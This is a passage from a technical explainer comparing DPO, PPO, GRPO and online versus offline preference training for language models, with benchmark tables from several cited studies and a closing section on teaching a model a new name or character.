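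PPO can also fail to reach its optimum. Rafailov and colleagues rewrite its objective and find a term, β log Z(x), that doesn't affect the best policy but keeps the gradient from becoming very noisy. PPO has to estimate this term with a value model, which can be hard to train, or use a rough approximation.

### Does an implicit reward generalise as well?

The equivalence theorem treats a reward as a list of scores. In practice, a network has to predict the scores of new answers, and two networks that give the same scores on the training pairs can give different scores elsewhere. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward using the same starting models, training pairs and loss.

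In a controlled test, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. After training, both the separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the reward model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the implicit reward mostly ranked disagreement above agreement in the new wordings.

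This can happen because of the softmax. When training raises one token's probability, the most likely alternatives lose the most probability, and these often include words with the same meaning. Lowering a rejected token's probability can likewise raise the probabilities of its synonyms. A separate reward model's score depends only on the activations, which tend to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

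The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked new pairs correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | The same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
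| Mathematics | The same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards generalised worse than explicit reward models when the wording changed, but better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result. The over-optimisation experiments also showed that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's own answers. The paraphrase result is a reason to test a renamed assistant with introductions worded differently from the chosen answers, since a model trained on "I am Aster" might become less likely to say "My name is Aster".

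### Why reinforcement learning might do better

Swamy and colleagues ask why most published comparisons favour methods that use a reward model. The reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements, so going through a reward model can only lose information.

To isolate the cause, they trained two groups of Pythia models with DPO. The first group trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The second group did better, even though the reward model had learned from the same human pairs and started from the same SFT model.

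Both groups used the same optimiser and the same form of regularisation, which weakens explanations based on either. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to generate fresh summaries hardly helped, so the benefit didn't seem to come from extra samples making optimisation easier. The advantage persisted when all the training pairs came from a single model, which suggests that it doesn't depend on training the reward model on unusually varied data. Separate reward models ranked unfamiliar summaries better than implicit reward models did, but they were also better on familiar data, so generalisation alone couldn't be the root cause.

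Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one, and that networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first learns a simple reward model, then searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward model, while DPO has to search among all policies.

Shi and colleagues make the difference in difficulty explicit. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each next token by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales. For the last token, $q$ is the reward of the finished answer. For an earlier token $y_t$, it depends on every possible continuation:

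$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\,q(s \mid x,\, y_{\le t})/\beta}\Big]$$

A reward model can score an introduction just by checking whether the finished answer contains the right name, but the policy, before writing the name, has to favour openings that tend to lead to it.

They also prove that this can make DPO need more data. In a task with two-token answers, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. But achieving the better rate requires a search over subsets of features that is impractical at scale. The bound proven for a practical method is too loose to show an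 advantage in the range where DPO's lower bound applies.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. In their tests, fresh sampling added at most about one percentage point to the win rate on two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a human-written summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary. Both results fit the prediction, but neither is decisive, because two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L would be of little use under any theory.

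Razin and colleagues raise a more direct objection. They trained Pythia 1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, slightly more than the separate reward model's 98.0%, although the model couldn't generate a single correct route. An implicit reward can therefore be accurate even when the model can't produce good answers. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 only requires training to multiply the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 22,000, and the correct answer can still be extremely rare after that.

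This counts against the theory as an explanation of why implicit rewards rank answers less accurately. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and writing may still explain why RLHF produces better policies. Swamy and colleagues' theory also predicts that the gap will close with enough preference data. In their experiments, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the dataset grew, which they take to mean that closing it on summarisation would take far more preference pairs than they had.

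## Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

In theory, either DPO or reinforcement learning can perform better, depending on the data and on what the networks can represent. The first experiments favoured DPO, but experiments from 2024 favoured PPO. Work from 2025 suggests that the choice between them matters less than whether the model keeps training on new answers it generates itself.

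### The first comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against PPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, so the researchers could plot reward against KL divergence for each run. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Because PPO had the true reward in that version, its deficit must have come from poor optimisation rather than a bad reward model.

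In the second task, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. PPO's results got much worse when sampling was more random. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when asked to consider conciseness, but 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summary 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

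For the third task, dialogue, the researchers had no working PPO model. They tried a public one but found no prompt or setting at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B. Instead, they compared DPO with a method that samples 128 answers from an SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did at least as well, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with PPO.

### The 2024 results in favour of PPO

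PPO has many settings, and a poor choice can make a model worse than it was before training. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured this with Code Llama 34B on introductory programming problems. The table shows how many problems the model solved within five attempts as they added three changes to PPO, one at a time.

| Training | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
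| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, 64 answers per batch | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + a reference model that slowly follows the policy | 44.4% |

(An advantage is how much better an answer did than expected.) Early comparisons may therefore have tested DPO against a badly tuned rival.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences about dialogue, using the improved version of PPO and, for comparison, DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and judged the rest ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the latest model writes new answers, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This narrowed PPO's lead, with GPT-4 preferring PPO's answer in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%.

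The gap was much larger on a safety dataset. The starting model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, which rose to 55.4% with DPO and 99.5% with PPO. Running SFT on safe answers first and removing pairs whose two answers had the same safety label raised DPO's rate to 95.8%. Iterative DPO, which uses fresh answers, reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO, but its answers were much less helpful, scoring −2.96 compared with PPO's +1.69.

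DPO's worst results were in competitive programming. On the CodeContests dataset, the SFT model solved 15.2% of test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%. The DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code, which looks like the result of a broken run. PPO also had information that DPO lacked, because it tested every program the model wrote, while DPO used a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. On the introductory problems, however, iterative DPO used the same tests to label the model's own programs and still scored 34.2%, below SFT.

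*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison fairer by giving both methods the same labelled pairs. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that averaged 56.8 across the paper's 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
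| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, which is small compared with the difference of about six points between the best and worst datasets. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. It also led by an average of 2.3 points on safety. Nearly all of that lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO cut it to 79.4, and the rest came from the StackExchange data.

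PPO-trained models were also far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems than DPO models trained from the same preference pairs. This may explain some of the PPO models' lead in reasoning.

Better reward models did little to improve PPO's results. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on mathematical word problems. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse. PPO was also sensitive to the choice of training prompts. With Llama 3 8B, PPO averaged 65.8 and DPO 64.1, but adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training lowered its average to 58.9.

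### Fresh answers or fixed ones

Unlike DPO, PPO trains on answers the model generates during training, uses a separate reward model, learns from a score for each answer instead of a comparison between answers, and has a different loss. Researchers have to change these separately to find out which of them matter.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO, on T5 models with 770 million parameters and four preference datasets. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled preferences in place of a human judge. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs labelled by this model. The online version first fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs generated by the current policy.

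At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, which gave the offline method an advantage.

They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the pairs were in random order, the new model did little better than with ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, although the answers and labels were the same. The pairs therefore have to match what the policy is producing when it learns from them. Neither the greater variety of answers nor the labels from a separate preference model explains the gap between online and offline training. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which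 suggests that the match can be approximate.

Offline training on pairs of answers from the finished online policy didn't help much either, even though those answers were far better than the ones in the original data. Offline training worked better on answers close to what the starting model would write.

These were small models, and the 2024 studies as a whole used models that are now old. The main addition since then is a direct test of online DPO on a more recent chat model. Online DPO repeats a short cycle, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes for a version with an AI judge:

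1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judge picks the better one.
3. The policy takes a DPO step on that pair.

The judge can be a reward model, another language model, or the policy itself. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a self-rewarding method in which the policy scores its own answers out of five.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, from Meta, compares offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For general instructions, the same reward model scored the answers in every run, and DPO trained on pairs made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the model wrote them, and this copy was updated to match the policy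 every few steps.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on newly generated answers made a large difference, but the choice between online DPO and GRPO made little. The two methods performed about equally in mathematics, and on Arena-Hard each scored higher with one of the judges. The AlpacaEval figures use GPT-4 as the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO scored 60.1 instead of 83.1.

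The training answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, updating the copy that writes the answers only once every 100 steps gave a score of 58.9, as good as fully online training. Updating less often can make training more efficient, because a program can write many answers in parallel between updates.

The next table sets out what each comparison changes.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
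| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO and PPO (Ivison and colleagues) | Samples, reward model, pairs or scores, and loss | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| PPO with a 13B or a 70B reward model (Ivison and colleagues) | Size of the reward model | 70B ahead by 0.6 points |
| Offline and online IPO (Tang and colleagues) | Samples and source of the labels | Online clearly ahead |
| Online IPO and the same pairs shuffled (Tang and colleagues) | Order of the pairs | Original order usually ahead |
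| Offline and online DPO (Meta) | Age of the samples | Online ahead by 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Online DPO and GRPO (Meta) | Loss, and pairs or scores | About equal |

None of these rows isolates the difference between a separate and an implicit reward. That would take two online DPO runs, one using a separate reward model to label the fresh pairs and the other using the policy's own implicit reward. The last row also does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using scores. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compares scores with pairwise labels from AI judges. Its own method, which trains on scores, did better than online versions of DPO-style losses, but it also uses a different loss.

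Fresh pairs are also only as good as their labels, which may be why they didn't help DPO in He and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments.

### GRPO with a group of two

GRPO turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of a group of $G$ answers into advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with clipping as in PPO. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing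 from that problem.

The total upward push in this example, 2 × 1.73, equals the total downward push, 6 × 0.58. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, use this balance to rewrite the GRPO objective for right-or-wrong rewards. For one prompt, with $p$ for the share of correct answers, it is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar\rho^{+} - \bar\rho^{-}\big)$$

Here $\bar\rho^{+}$ and $\bar\rho^{-}$ are the averages, over the correct and the wrong answers respectively, of the clipped ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The difference between these averages equals the average difference over all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so GRPO compares each of the two correct answers with each of the six wrong ones.

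Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, take this to its limit with a group of two. If one answer is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. Before clipping takes effect, the policy moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Apart from the division by length, this is the bracket in the DPO gradient. DPO multiplies that bracket by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. GRPO has no such weight, but useful pairs become rarer as the model improves. At a success rate of 50%, half of all groups contain one right and one wrong answer, and at 95% fewer than one in ten do.

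Wu and colleagues compared training on groups of two sampled answers with training on groups of 16, using three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average score achieved with groups of 16, using an eighth as many sampled answers and 21% of the training time. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 47.2% to 75.2% on MATH-500 in 2.4 hours with groups of two, and to 75.9% in 9.3 hours with groups of 16.

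Some losses were larger than the average. After training on a different set of problems, the same model scored 64.8% on a competition benchmark with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16. On a harder competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with groups of two solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% when trained with the larger groups.

Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether GRPO works because it contrasts good answers with bad ones, as they conclude, or because a large group gives an accurate average, which is the older explanation. They also prove that in a group of two, a correct answer gets an average advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one $-p$, where $p$ is the model's true success rate. Subtracting $p$ from the reward gives the same values, so the older explanation also predicts that small groups can work if training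 covers enough of them.

Their definition of a contrastive loss is also broad, covering any loss whose gradient raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others. It would include the unweighted baseline from the original DPO experiments, which repeated "when" over and over, so knowing that a method's loss is contrastive is little help in predicting how the method behaves.

### Why GRPO is not DPO

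Gaikwad proves that GRPO cannot, in general, be rewritten as DPO, because the way GRPO treats a pair of answers depends on the other answers in the group. The proof uses four answers with different rewards.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage in a group of A and B | Advantage in a group of all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | +1 | +1.3 |
| B | 0.6 | −1 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | – | −0.3 |
| D | −0.2 | – | −1.4 |

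The gap between A and B is 2.0 in the small group and about 0.9 in the large one. GRPO makes answer B less likely in the small group and more likely in the large one. In DPO, the margin between A and B depends only on those two answers and the prompt.

The two results are compatible. Gaikwad's objection doesn't apply when every group has two answers, because there are no others to affect the pair. But with two answers, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so a reward of 1.0 against 0.99 has the same effect as 1.0 against 0. A group of two therefore reduces scores to a preference label. This loses no information when answers are simply right or wrong, the only case Wu and colleagues analyse, but it could matter when a reward model gives graded scores.

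The downward push also seems to have a different effect in reinforcement learning than in DPO, where it sometimes steadily guided the model towards its final answers. When Wang and colleagues extended their analysis of the two pushes to PPO and GRPO, they found that the downward push worked against the upward one instead. They suggest that the downward push keeps the model exploring by stopping it from settling too early on one kind of answer.

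### DPO in current training pipelines

DPO first became popular among open models. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct as early examples. According to Xu and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO at the time. GRPO became widely known in 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1.

Developers can also use both. Olmo 3's Instruct model went through SFT, then DPO on a fixed set of pairs, then reinforcement learning. This order suits GRPO, in which the model learns from a group of answers only if some are better than others. An offline stage such as DPO takes little compute and can bring the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning can continue from there.

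The two methods also suit different kinds of feedback. Offline DPO needs only existing preference pairs, which makes it convenient for tone and general helpfulness. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code, where a program can check each new answer, though Meta's online DPO did as well as GRPO on checkable problems. Developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their training, so the open models are better evidence of what works than of how common each method is.

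### Names and characters

None of these comparisons tested whether a model takes on a new name or character. The closest is the film-review task, which concerns tone. DPO beat PPO on that task, but that version of PPO had evidently not optimised well. Dhoot and colleagues' comparison on attitudes to risk used distillation rather than reinforcement learning.

GRPO would probably struggle to teach a model a new name. A program could easily reward every answer that contains "Deep Qwen", but if the model starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saying "Deep" after "I'm", only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 answers would include the new name. The model would learn nothing from the other groups. Online DPO would have the same problem, because it too learns only from answers that the model already gives. Offline DPO and SFT avoid it because the developer writes the new name into the training data.

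A character is easier to reach by sampling, because most models' answers already vary a little in warmth or sarcasm, and a judge can score those differences from the first training step. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the trait gradually, though it would also strengthen anything else to which the judge gave high scores.
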